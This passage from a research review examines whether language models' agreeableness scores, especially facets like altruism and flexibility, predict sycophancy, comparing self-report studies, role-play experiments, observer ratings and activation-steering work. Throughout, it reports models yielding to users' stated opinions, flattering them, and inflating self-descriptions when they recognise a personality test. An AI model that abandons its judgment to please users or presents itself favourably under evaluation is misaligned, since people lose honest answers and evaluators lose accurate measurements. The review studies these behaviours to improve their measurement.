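GPT-4's agreeableness score was 3.64 when it answered one item at a time and 4.41 when it answered 20 at a time, an increase of 1.20 human standard deviations. Extraversion, conscientiousness and openness also rose, and neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. These models are now old, but the effect is large enough that scores from that period are hard to compare unless the studies used the same batch size.

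The researchers suggest that a larger batch of items makes it easier for a model to recognise a personality test. After seeing five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised that they came from a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test had about the same effect as showing it five items, even when it answered only one. This supports the researchers' explanation, because with a single item the model had no earlier answers to stay consistent with.

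The tendency to agree with items regardless of their content accounted for only part of the effect. Rewording every item so that agreement counted against the trait reduced GPT-4's average shift from 0.81 points to 0.38. Paraphrasing the items and changing their order made little difference.

The shift also varied between models. Going from one item to ten moved the average trait by 0.98 human standard deviations in Llama 3, but by 0.18 in Llama 2. Two models could therefore score the same when they answer items one at a time and differ by 0.8 standard deviations when they answer in batches. Sending each item separately avoids this problem, although a newer model may recognise a personality test from a single item.

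Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, studied the same bias in nine models without repeating the batch experiment. They asked each model to play 50 characters with known Big Five profiles and to answer twice as each character, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. The difference between the two scores shows how far a questionnaire can be faked.

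On ordinary rating scales, the instruction to make a good impression had a consistently large effect. The researchers then put the same 60 statements into 30 pairs and asked which statement in each pair described the character better. The two statements came from different domains, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated them almost equally desirable, so neither was the obvious choice for making a good impression. The effect became much smaller. The scores still largely matched the characters' intended profiles, though how closely depended on the model.

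Paired statements could also help measure facets, but 60 statements allow only about 12 per domain, or two for each of the six IPIP-NEO agreeableness facets. A facet version would need many more. The study also measured how much models exaggerate when told to, which may differ from how much they do so by default.

Social desirability makes it especially hard to tell whether a model is kind or compliant. A model that picks the most admirable answers should score near the maximum on Altruism but not on Flexibility, because going along with unreasonable suggestions isn't especially admirable. A model that really is kind and independent would have the same profile. The advice that Ren and colleagues collected favoured kindness much more firmly than giving way, which is compatible with either explanation.

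### Which objections defeat a facet score

The most damaging objections show that a facet score doesn't depend on what the facet's items are about. Yes-saying causes this problem when a model agrees equally with an item and its opposite, and no correction can then make the score valid.

A facet score is also invalid if it measures only general desirability. If the models with the highest altruism scores also scored highest on modesty, tidiness and calm, the altruism items would be measuring how favourably each model describes itself. This risk is greater for facets than for domains because facets have fewer items and overlap more.

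Failure to reproduce the human factor structure is less serious. It rules out statements such as "this model is more agreeable than 98% of people", which assume that the items work the same way in models and people. The items may still be useful for comparing models with each other. For example, the four short-form cooperation items might reliably track how firmly different models reject insults and revenge, even if the items' intercepts and loadings differ between models and people. It would be safer to give such a scale a plainer name than "cooperation".

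Sühr, Dorner and colleagues go further and recommend replacing human tests with tests designed around how AI systems actually differ. They suggest that trust may be meaningless for a language model. That is plausible for items about other people's intentions, but models can still differ in how readily they accept a user's claims, and a new test could measure this directly. They are also right that invariance can't be assumed even between models. If one developer trains its assistant to deny having feelings, that assistant may reject "Love to help others" for reasons unrelated to altruism.

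If social desirability bias raised every model's altruism score by the same amount, the models' ranking would stay the same and only the comparison with people would be wrong. But Salecha and colleagues found that the shifts differ greatly between models, so researchers have to show that the differences in scores are larger than the differences in bias.

### Checks for a new study

No published study of agreeableness facets seems to have passed all the checks that these results call for. A new study that compares default assistants should do the following:

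- Use models as the respondents, count close variants of the same base model as related, and avoid using repeated runs or characters to validate the assistants' own scores.
- Check that models which agree more with an item agree less with its opposite, using balanced scales where possible.
- Repeat the inventory with reversed answer options, different wording and larger batches. A difference between two models is informative only if it is clearly larger than these changes produce.
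- Ask each model to answer honestly and then to make the best possible impression. If its altruism score is the same both times, the test can't tell an honest answer from a flattering one.
- Compare matching facets across two inventories. IPIP-NEO altruism should correlate more strongly with HEXACO Altruism than with Patience or Flexibility. The lead of 0.40 that Serapio-García and colleagues required for domains may be too strict here, since facets of the same domain normally correlate.
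- Test for equal loadings and intercepts before comparing models with people. If there are too few models for this test, report the models' scores without human percentiles.

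## Testing the scores against sycophancy

If a high agreeableness score reflects a readiness to yield, models that score high should yield to users more often than models that score low. Two studies have tested this with default assistants, and a third tested a related idea with characters. All three report agreeableness as a single score, so their results provide only indirect evidence about the facets.

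### Default assistants and moral dilemmas

Han and colleagues compared self-ratings with behaviour in 12 tuned models. Six were small (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) and six were large, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each model took the BFI and, separately, tests of risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy.

The sycophancy test follows the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, in which people often went along with a group's wrong answer. The model reads a moral dilemma and answers yes or no. It then gets the same dilemma with a message from a user who picks the opposite answer, calls it the more ethical choice and asks what the model thinks. The score is the percentage of dilemmas on which the model switches to the user's answer.

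A model can switch answers on this test without being sycophantic. The dilemmas have no correct answers, so a model that switches hasn't abandoned a correct one. The test also has no control in which the model sees the dilemma twice without the user's opinion. Some models probably change a few answers even without that opinion, and the test counts those changes as yielding.

Based on research on people, Han and colleagues expected more agreeable models to switch more. Across all 12 models, they found almost no relationship (a coefficient of 0.91, not significant). The relationship was negative in the small models (−10.46) and positive in the large ones (+6.61), both with p < 0.01.

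The evidence that large models resemble people and small ones don't is thin. Each group had only six models, and each model contributed 27 runs. The published description of the analysis includes an allowance for differences between temperatures and prompts, but none for differences between models. If the analysis treated the 162 runs in each group as separate respondents, the p-values are far too small, and one or two unusual models could have produced either result. The four Llama models and the four Qwen models both included small and large versions. Their coefficients were −2.90 and −1.80 respectively, and neither was significant.

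The results of the other tests were no better. Han and colleagues counted how often each trait's link with behaviour had the direction expected from research on people. Agreeableness had the highest rate, 62% across the tests, but its confidence interval included the 50% expected by chance. Only about 24% of all the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those had the expected direction.

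### Asking about the behaviour itself

Agreeableness may be too broad to predict one behaviour. Even in people, a Big Five trait rarely correlates above 0.20 with a specific action. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore compared the BFI with questions about the behaviour itself. They based the questions on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts people's actions from their intentions. In people, the two correlate at about 0.47.

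The study covered 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, and used 52 dilemmas for the sycophancy test. The intention questions concerned two policies, judging independently and deferring when uncertain. The researchers ran each model with 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt. They calculated the correlation between self-report and behaviour for each model, then averaged the results.

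| Self-report | Where the model took the sycophancy test | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| BFI agreeableness | Same conversation | 0.06 |
| Intention | Same conversation | 0.47 |
| Intention | Separate conversation | −0.07 |

The best Big Five correlations were 0.06 for sycophancy, 0.06 for risk-taking and 0.07 for honesty, and none was distinguishable from zero. Of the 88 correlations between Big Five traits and behaviour in individual models, three reached p < 0.05, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance.

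The intention questions predicted behaviour as well as they do in people, but only when the answers were still in the conversation. Asking the questions had changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict. The models switched their answers on almost none of the dilemmas after questions about judging independently, on 43% after questions about deferring, and on 55% in a fresh conversation.

Much of the 0.47 seems to come from this gap between the two policies. Kocielnik and colleagues compared matched runs of the same model and found almost no correlation (−0.02) between how much stated intention differed between the policies and how much switching did. So knowing a model's exact rating of its intention added little to knowing which questions it had just answered.

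Even the BFI, which doesn't ask about deferring to users, affected the test. Models that had just completed it switched their answers on 17% of dilemmas, less than a third of the rate in a fresh conversation. Giving the inventory and the sycophancy test in one conversation could therefore make a model look much firmer than it is with ordinary users, so researchers should always give them in separate conversations.

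The near-zero correlation for agreeableness is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares runs of the same model rather than different assistants. It shows whether a model yields more in the runs where it rates itself as more agreeable, but those self-ratings hardly varied, with a standard deviation within a model of 0.13 points on the five-point scale. The variation was also mostly noise, since scores from matched runs in different conversations correlated at only 0.07. If only the repeatable part of a score can predict behaviour, the correlation could not have been higher than √0.07, or about 0.26, even if that part predicted behaviour perfectly.

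Kocielnik and colleagues also compared the models with one another, which comes closer to testing whether an assistant's score predicts its sycophancy. Models with higher agreeableness scores yielded slightly less (a standardised coefficient of −0.27), but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.92 to 0.38, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive. The researchers call comparisons between 11 models underpowered. They suggest that self-reports may still help in choosing between models, but these figures don't support using agreeableness to choose the least sycophantic one.

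In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), observers' ratings of a chatbot's agreeableness correlated 0.47 with its sycophancy, so the problem may be with the self-ratings rather than the trait.

### Agreeable and disagreeable characters

The strongest positive results come from role-play. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) described 275 characters and had 13 small open models play each one. The characters ranged from a monk who prays for the relief of suffering to a private equity partner who strips the assets of failing manufacturers. The descriptions didn't label any character as agreeable or disagreeable.

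To score the characters, the researchers adapted 40 IPIP items from four facets (trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy). Each facet had five positively keyed and five reverse-keyed items, so a habit of agreeing with everything would cancel out. The model rated how well each item described the character, so the score describes the character, not the model.

The sycophancy test used 4,950 prompts on 33 topics, such as parenting, diet and immigration. In each prompt, a user gave an opinion and asked for agreement, as in "Don't you agree?" The model had to begin its answer with "agree", "disagree", "partially agree" or "partially disagree". Agreement scored 1, disagreement 0 and either partial answer 0.5. The table gives each model's average score as a default assistant, when playing the less agreeable half of the characters, and when playing the more agreeable half.

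| Model | Correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy | Default assistant | Less agreeable characters | More agreeable characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
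| SmolLM3 3B | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Yi 6B | −0.29 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with users significantly more. But in all nine, even the more agreeable half agreed less than the default assistant did. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy, and one of the largest drops from the default assistant to the characters. According to the line that Shah and colleagues fitted to its scores, a character with the highest possible agreeableness would score 0.24 for sycophancy, well below the default assistant's 0.36. In these models, an agreeable persona is therefore riskier than a disagreeable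 one but not riskier than no persona.

The correlation can also be high when behaviour changes little. OLMo 3 7B has a correlation of 0.85, but its two groups of characters differ by only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama's less agreeable characters averaged 0.01, so they had almost no room to differ from one another. This may explain why its correlation falls from 0.87 to 0.58 when calculated from the characters' ranks instead of their scores. GPT-OSS 20B has a negative result, but its two groups differ by only 0.015. Shah and colleagues suggest that larger models may resist the effect, but GPT-OSS is the only model they tested with more than 8 billion parameters.

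Shah and colleagues give two different figures for their largest effect. The abstract puts the difference between more and less agreeable characters at up to 2.33 standard deviations, and the introduction attributes this to SmolLM3 3B. In the results, SmolLM3's effect is 0.46 and the largest is 1.28, for OLMo 3 7B. The 0.46 fits the paper's other data, since SmolLM3's two groups differ by 0.052 and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.12. The abstract in the conference proceedings, published in July 2026, still gives 2.33, but 1.28 is the better figure to cite.

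### What the character scores leave open

The test can't separate flattery from shared opinions. If a user says that grades cause stress and schools should abolish them, a gentle therapist character might agree because such a person would hold that view. A sycophantic character would also agree with a user who said the opposite. The study didn't include opposite versions of its prompts, so some of the correlation may reflect the opinions kind people hold, or the opinions models assign to them.

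The same description also shaped both scores, as in Serapio-García and colleagues' comparison of questionnaire answers with social media posts. A model that reads about a selfless monk will rate him as altruistic, then write warm answers for him.

Shah and colleagues say they checked the automatic scoring against human judgements, but the appendix they refer to describes only the scoring rules. The fixed answer format makes gross errors unlikely. The score of 0.5 for both kinds of partial answer is a larger concern, because a character who always mostly agreed would get the same score as one who always mostly disagreed.

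The choice of facets matters more for the question of kindness and compliance. Shah and colleagues used the four facets they considered most relevant to sycophancy, leaving out morality and modesty. If honest characters flatter less, including morality could have lowered the correlation. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives separate results for the four facets, so the correlation of 0.87 could come mainly from trusting characters who believe the user, or from sympathetic ones who don't want to hurt anyone's feelings. The researchers have released their code and data, so it may be possible to calculate a correlation for each facet.

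Even then, the facets might be hard to separate. The sample characters differ most obviously in how much they care about other people, so a child protection worker is likely to score higher than an asset-stripping financier on all four facets. A better set would include kind characters who argue, such as a devoted nurse who contradicts doctors, and selfish ones who go along with everybody.

### Why one agreeable persona changed so little

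The agreeable persona in the study by Han and colleagues barely affected switching on the dilemmas. They tested three ways of assigning it, such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." The persona's coefficients ranged from about 3.6 to 4.4 for self-rated agreeableness and from −0.05 to 0.32 for switching. At least one of the three ways significantly affected switching, but even a coefficient of 0.32 is a difference of at most about a third of a standard deviation.

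This seems to contradict the large correlations in Shah's study because the two studies made different comparisons. Han and colleagues compared an agreeable persona with the default assistant, while Shah and colleagues calculated correlations across characters, excluding the default assistant. Shah's agreeable characters aren't more sycophantic than the default assistant either, and in the nine models with positive correlations they are less sycophantic.

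A default assistant may already be close to the agreeable end of the scale, so telling it to be agreeable changes little, whereas telling it to be a ruthless financier changes a lot. This would explain why Han's persona had little effect, but not why Shah's agreeable characters scored so far below the default assistant. Perhaps any detailed character gives a model opinions of its own, and so more reason to disagree.

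The wording of Han's personas may also have mattered. Besides "agreeable", the keywords were "supportive", "compassionate", "cooperative" and "empathetic". Most of these describe kindness, and none directly describes giving way. In HEXACO terms, the instruction probably raised Altruism more than Flexibility. If so, and if kindness and compliance are separate in models, we would expect the effect on switching to be small. A researcher could test this by repeating the experiment with one persona that is "compassionate and generous" and another that is "accommodating and quick to compromise".

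Model size is a less convincing explanation. Han's sample included much larger models than Shah's, but both studies tested Qwen 2.5 7B, which had a positive correlation of 0.40 in Shah's. Han and colleagues report the persona's effect for all their models together, so we can't tell whether it was larger in the small ones.

The difference between the tests could matter more. Han's models had to abandon an answer they had already given, while Shah's models had no earlier answer to defend. Agreeable characters may readily endorse other people's opinions but still hold on to their own. Researchers could check this by giving both tests to the same characters and including the default assistant in each comparison.

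### Evidence from prompts built on facets

The most direct work on facets comes from two studies by Jain, Yost and Abdullah, neither of which gave the models an inventory. In the first, they looked for each HEXACO domain inside four small Llama and Qwen models. They recorded a model's internal activity on prompts that showed a high or low level of a trait and took the average difference as the direction for that trait. They then did the same for sycophancy. If agreeableness drives sycophancy, the directions for agreeableness and sycophancy should be similar.

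Extraversion was the closest match to sycophancy. Honesty-Humility was also notably similar, while openness, conscientiousness and emotionality had little or no similarity. The researchers don't single out agreeableness as a strong match. The directions depend on the example prompts, so enthusiastic wording in both the sycophantic and the extraverted examples could make the two look related. The results are preliminary, and the researchers had planned but not yet run tests of individual facets.

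In the second study, *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain and colleagues used their three proposed combinations of facets as personas for a Gemma 2 model. They tested each persona in 948 situations with social pressure, such as flattery or the risk of conflict. The replies looked much alike. A language model that read only the text identified the type of persona 57.8% of the time, and it was best at recognising the approval-seeking type, which flattered more. The Gemma model's internal activity separated the types perfectly from the 14th layer onwards.

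The classifier may have separated the personas perfectly just by detecting the wording of their system prompts, which differed for each persona. The researchers therefore also tested situations without personas, and a classifier still separated the three types with 96.7% accuracy. But each situation was meant to bring out one type, so the situations also differed in content, and the classifier may have recognised the kind of pressure rather than the kind of sycophancy.

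If assistants yield for different reasons but give similar replies, a simple count of how often they yield may not correlate well with any single facet. Researchers would need to measure flattery separately from yielding to tell those reasons apart.

### Why a dozen models are not enough

Nobody seems to have published the obvious test, which would give many default assistants a facet inventory and correlate each facet with sycophancy. Twelve models, the number in Han's study, would be far too few for it. With n models, a correlation r is significant if

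t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

exceeds a threshold, which for 12 models is 2.23. Solving for r gives 0.58. Any correlation between −0.58 and 0.58 would have p > 0.05, even though a correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 would be very useful for predicting sycophancy.

| True correlation | Chance that 12 models give a significant result | Models needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9% | 194 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 85 |
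| 0.5 | 38% | 29 |

The first row is the most realistic if models resemble people, whose traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour. A study of 12 models would then miss a real effect about nine times in ten. If it did detect the effect, it would greatly overestimate its size, because only a correlation of 0.58 or more would be statistically significant.

Running each model more often doesn't solve this, because there are still only 12 scores to correlate. The calculation also assumes that the models are unrelated. Han's sample had four Llama models, four Qwen models and one each from four other families. If models from the same family behaved identically, the sample would amount to six cases, and a correlation would have to exceed 0.81.

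Testing facets makes the problem worse because it requires more tests. A HEXACO study would probably test the four agreeableness facets plus Sincerity and Altruism. If none of the six were really linked to sycophancy and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 26%. The usual correction for six tests raises the correlation needed for significance with 12 models to about 0.72.

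Testing whether sycophancy comes from compliance or kindness also requires comparing its correlation with Flexibility to its correlation with Altruism. A significant result for Flexibility and a non-significant one for Altruism wouldn't show that Flexibility matters more, since the two correlations might be 0.60 and 0.55. If the true correlations were 0.4 for Flexibility and zero for Altruism, and the two facets were unrelated to each other, a study would need about 90 models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

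### How similar scores hide a link

A correlation also shrinks when all the models have similar scores. The formula is

restricted r = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

where r is the correlation over a wide range of scores and u is the standard deviation in the sample divided by the standard deviation over the wide range. It assumes that the trait has the same effect on behaviour throughout.

| Spread of scores compared with the wide range | Correlation | Models needed for an 80% chance |
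|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.50 | 29 |
| Half | 0.28 | 100 |
| A quarter | 0.14 | about 380 |

This could explain why Kocielnik and colleagues found an average correlation of zero between agreeableness and switching when their models played 30 other characters, such as a makeup artist, a lobbyist and a former Olympic discus thrower. They had chosen the characters for variety in general, and the agreeableness scores had a standard deviation of only 0.16 points on the five-point scale. In Shah's study, the standard deviation for Llama 3.1 8B was equivalent to about 0.8 points, five times as large. With a fifth of the spread, its correlation of 0.87 would fall to about 0.33, and the 0.64 for LFM2 2.6B to about 0.16. Noise would reduce them further, because the scores of Kocielnik's characters correlated only 0.17 between conversations.

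Scores often have a narrow spread because they cluster near the top of the scale. An assistant that would help almost anybody and one that would help anybody may both give the highest rating to every altruism item, which would make their altruism scores identical. The usual correction for restricted range can't recover this difference because the scores don't contain it.

A ceiling effect probably doesn't explain the weak results for default assistants so far. Kocielnik and colleagues found no Big Five scores at the very top or bottom of the scale in the runs without characters, and the models differed reliably from one another. But their check counted only scores within 0.5% of either end, so it wouldn't have detected a group of models that all scored around 4.5. It also covered agreeableness as a whole, which can stay below the ceiling while one of its facets reaches it.

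A ceiling effect is most likely to distort the results for Altruism. In the advice that Ren and colleagues collected, every model scored close to the maximum on Altruism, while Flexibility scores were lower and more varied. Suppose both facets would correlate 0.5 with sycophancy over a wide range of scores, but a ceiling cuts the spread of Altruism scores to a quarter. The measured correlations would then be about 0.5 for Flexibility and 0.14 for Altruism. Sycophancy would appear to come from compliance and have little to do with kindness, even though both facets are equally related to it.

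Researchers can reduce this problem by publishing each facet's standard deviation beside its correlation and by adding harder items. Any assistant can easily endorse "Love to help others", but answers should vary more on an item that sets kindness against another goal, such as one about telling a grieving friend an unwelcome truth. Responses to the behavioural test also need to vary widely. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with every opinion in Shah's study, so no trait could have predicted its answers.

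The quickest improvement would be to give a sycophancy test to the 56 tuned models whose IPIP-NEO answers Meyer and colleagues have already collected. If the models were unrelated, that sample would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.37. Half of the users' objections should be correct, so the test can distinguish models that give in to anyone from models that respond to good arguments. The IPIP-NEO has no equivalent of Flexibility, but the study could test whether models that describe themselves as trusting accept a user's mistakes more often.

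## Measuring agreeableness without self-report

Because self-ratings have predicted models' behaviour poorly, researchers have looked for other measures. They can have observers rate a model's conversations, ask the model to choose an action in a described situation, or examine its internal activity. None of these methods has yet produced separate scores for the agreeableness facets of a default assistant.

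### Ratings by people

The 0.47 correlation between rated agreeableness and sycophancy comes from *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, by Jean Rehani and colleagues. Each participant read one conversation in which a user discussed a personal or moral problem with a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge their view. Participants then rated the chatbot on statements about sycophancy and on the BFI-10, a ten-item Big Five questionnaire.

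The final sycophancy scale has eight statements in three groups: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's viewpoint without questioning it), obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please), and excitement (enthusiasm for the conversation). The table gives correlations for two samples, of 291 and 295 people.

| | Correlation with agreeableness (first, second sample) | Correlation with trust (first, second sample) |
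|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy overall | 0.47, 0.26 | −0.08, −0.11 |
| Uncritical agreement | 0.48, 0.32 | −0.01, 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | 0.29, 0.04 | −0.26, −0.34 |
| Excitement | 0.35, 0.36 | 0.24, 0.25 |

The overall correlation fell from 0.47 in the first sample to 0.26 in the second. Chance differences between raters would rarely produce a drop that large (p ≈ 0.003). But raters in the first sample all read the same 16 conversations, and those in the second read a different set, so a few unusual conversations could have changed the result. Reports that cite the 0.47 should therefore also cite the 0.26.

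People seem to have viewed supportive chatbots, but not necessarily obsequious ones, as agreeable. In the second sample, obsequiousness was almost unrelated to agreeableness, and in both samples people trusted obsequious chatbots less.

The wording of the items probably explains part of the link between agreeableness and uncritical agreement. The BFI-10 has only two agreeableness items, one about trusting people and a reverse-keyed one about finding fault with others. A chatbot that questions a user's assumptions is finding fault, so the same behaviour lowers its scores for both agreeableness and uncritical agreement. Two items are also too few to give facet scores, so the study can't show whether raters were responding to kindness or compliance.

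The study also can't show that more agreeable assistants are more sycophantic, because its chatbots had instructions to flatter or challenge. Testing that would require people to rate many default assistants, preferably with the HEXACO, which has a version for observers.

Even then, a questionnaire written to describe people may not work for chatbots. In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) had 395 people rate conversational agents across three experiments. In the third experiment, the BFI-2 had poor reliability, and its items didn't form interpretable groups. Agreeableness partly carried over to machines in the researchers' own questionnaire, which treats honesty as a separate dimension, much as the HEXACO does.

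Dregger and colleagues also describe an inventory that Contreras built in 2026 from language models' responses, without starting from human traits. One of its five factors was deference. A separate deference score would help researchers tell compliance from kindness, but Dregger and colleagues warn that factors found this way may be familiar traits under new names. Researchers could check this by comparing deference scores with HEXACO Flexibility scores in the same models.

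### Ratings by language models

Human raters are slow and expensive, so Rehani's team also had three language models rate 838 conversations on the sycophancy scale. The gap between the flattering chatbot and the challenging one was much larger in the models' ratings (4.5 to 5.1 standard deviations) than in the two human samples (2.3 and 1.6).

This sharpness may be a weakness when the aim is to tell kinds of sycophancy apart. People rated the chatbots only about half a standard deviation apart on excitement, while the language models rated them more than 3.5 standard deviations apart. The models may have based their ratings of every item on a single overall judgment of each chatbot. If so, automated raters could be good at detecting sycophancy but bad at measuring its parts, and the same problem could affect ratings of agreeableness facets.

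Automated observers can also talk to the model they are rating. In *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025), several language models talked to a model with an assigned personality and then rated it. For agreeableness, their ratings matched those of human judges better than the model's self-ratings did, though there were few human ratings.

The observers' ratings followed the assigned personality less closely than the self-ratings did, but this is only weak evidence against the observers' ratings, because a model can copy an assigned trait from its prompt into a questionnaire without acting on it in conversation. The comparison with human judges is therefore more informative.

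### Choosing an action

A situational judgement test describes a problem and lists possible responses, instead of presenting statements such as "I am patient". Models seem more likely to answer questions in this format. Lee and colleagues found that TRAIT, their scenario-based benchmark, had a lower refusal rate than the personality questionnaires they compared it with.

Yost and colleagues built a HEXACO version set in police work. Experts wrote 20 scenarios, each with six reasonable responses, one for each HEXACO domain. GPT-4.1 then varied details such as urgency and danger to produce 4,000 scenarios. A model's agreeableness score is the share of scenarios in which it picks the agreeable response. Because the test contains no statements to agree with, a habit of agreeing can't raise this score.

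Most of the study concerns models playing police officers, but it also includes a model with no character assigned. That model picked the agreeable response 4.2% of the time, compared with about 17% expected from random choice. On the HEXACO questionnaire, it scored 3.25 out of 5 for agreeableness, almost exactly the average for the characters.

The model picked the conscientious response 57.6% of the time and the honest one 31.9%, so it rarely picked any other. This doesn't show that the model was disagreeable, because a model that rates the agreeable response only slightly below the conscientious one in every scenario would score zero on agreeableness. Psychologists call such scores ipsative because they rank traits within one respondent and don't measure how strong each trait is. The format also creates negative correlations between traits, since every conscientious choice is one fewer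 chance to be agreeable. Across characters, conscientiousness and agreeableness scores correlated −0.86.

Agreeableness scores from the test and the questionnaire correlated only modestly (0.33) in a run with 1,504 characters. Yost and colleagues also report that the six questionnaire scores together explained 94% of the variation in agreeable choices, but this is hard to believe given such weak individual correlations. The equivalent figure for Honesty-Humility was 99%, even though its test and questionnaire scores correlated −0.12. A regression with no intercept can inflate the explained variation in this way, so the 0.33 correlation is safer to cite.

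The test predicted scores on EmoBench, a benchmark of emotional intelligence, better than the questionnaire did. Across 500 characters, EmoBench scores correlated 0.70 with agreeable choices on the test and 0.51 with questionnaire agreeableness. Agreeable choices correlated only −0.11 with scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, so agreeable characters were barely less truthful. However, neither benchmark tests how models respond when a user objects to a correct answer.

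The test has only one response per domain, so it gives no facet scores. The agreeable responses may also mix traits that facets should separate. In one scenario, the agreeable strategy was to engage compassionately and give everyone equal attention, which sounds closer to HEXACO Altruism than to any of the four agreeableness facets. When judges rated how well each response fitted its domain, they disagreed more about agreeableness than about any other domain, by about half a point on a five-point scale.

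A facet version would need responses that set one facet against another. For example, a colleague might propose a rota that makes a new employee work every weekend. The model could show flexibility by accepting the rota to avoid an argument, or kindness by objecting on the employee's behalf, but not both. Its choices across many such scenarios would show which facet takes priority.

The scenarios by Liu and colleagues come closer to this. Each offers two options, and yielding, obedience, sincerity and modesty are measured separately, so a preference for following procedure can't crowd out the rest. Across the study's 20 patterns of behaviour, models' choices differed from their questionnaire scores by an average of 22.7 percentage points. In a fifth of the comparisons, the gap was at least 40 points.

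The choices were consistent, with profiles from two halves of the scenarios correlating at 0.93. But they depended on whether Liu and colleagues asked models what they would do themselves, what they would advise a user to do, or how they would carry out a task. Profiles from the first and third kinds of question correlated only 0.63 on average. So a model that says it would stand firm in an argument with a friend could still defer to a user who sets it a task.

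Liu and colleagues wrote both options to be sensible, which stops models from simply picking the nicer one. But this also means a high score for yielding may reflect reasonable compromise instead of sycophancy. The set has no scenarios for Altruism or Flexibility, so researchers can't use it to compare kindness with compliance directly.

### Trait directions in activations

The remaining method uses the model's internal state instead of its answers. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers that correlates with a trait.

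In their 2025 study, Jain and colleagues calculated each trait direction as the difference between two averages:

v = (mean activation on high prompts) − (mean activation on low prompts)

To compare two directions, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the average activation is (3, 1) on extraverted prompts and (1, 0) on introverted ones, the extraversion direction is the difference, (2, 1). If the sycophancy direction is (1, 2), the cosine similarity is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5), or 0.8.

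Jain and colleagues used 200 pairs of high and low prompts for each HEXACO domain and another 200 for sycophancy, in four models with at most 3 billion parameters. Extraversion was the closest match to sycophancy, but human observers gave a different ranking. In Rehani and colleagues' two samples, sycophancy correlated with rated extraversion at 0.27 and 0.16, less than with agreeableness. One possible reason is that HEXACO agreeableness leaves out warmth towards others, while HEXACO extraversion includes enthusiasm.

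The similarity between sycophancy and Honesty-Humility is harder to explain. Flatterers score low on this domain, so its direction should point away from sycophancy. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty is responsible. Modesty and Sincerity could easily be related to sycophancy in opposite ways, and a single direction for the whole domain can't show this.

Averaging the facets could also hide a strong link between sycophancy and one of them, such as Flexibility. Suppose the directions for the four agreeableness facets are equally long and orthogonal. If Flexibility has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with sycophancy and the other three facets have a similarity of zero, the averaged agreeableness direction will have a similarity of only 0.3.

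A similarity between directions doesn't show that one trait causes the other. Researchers can test causation by steering the model, which means adding a direction to its activations, and checking whether its behaviour changes. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) and *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) both used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, and steered a feature that seemed to represent agreeableness. This improved the model's results on some tasks in SocialEval, a test of social behaviour, and worsened them on others. Neither result separates the facets of agreeableness, and the two probably count as one piece of evidence because the feature has the same layer and index number in both papers.

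Steering can also change more than the intended trait. Liu and colleagues compared directions taken from models' final responses with directions taken from written reasons for each choice. The response-based directions more often caused side effects, such as dismissive or low-effort replies. A direction made from agreeable-sounding text may likewise capture a pleasant tone more than a readiness to give way.

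### Three recipes for sycophancy

The 2026 study by Jain and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to connect facets with sycophancy inside a model. The table gives the full recipe for each of the study's three modes of sycophancy.

| Reason for agreeing | High facets | Low facets |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Flexibility, Gentleness, Dependence | Prudence |
| Approval-seeking | Flexibility, Liveliness | Sincerity |
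| Conflict avoidance | Flexibility, Anxiety | Prudence |

The study used three sycophantic personas, a neutral one, and one that resists sycophancy. GPT-4o mini, the judge, identified the persona from the text 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from random guessing among the five.

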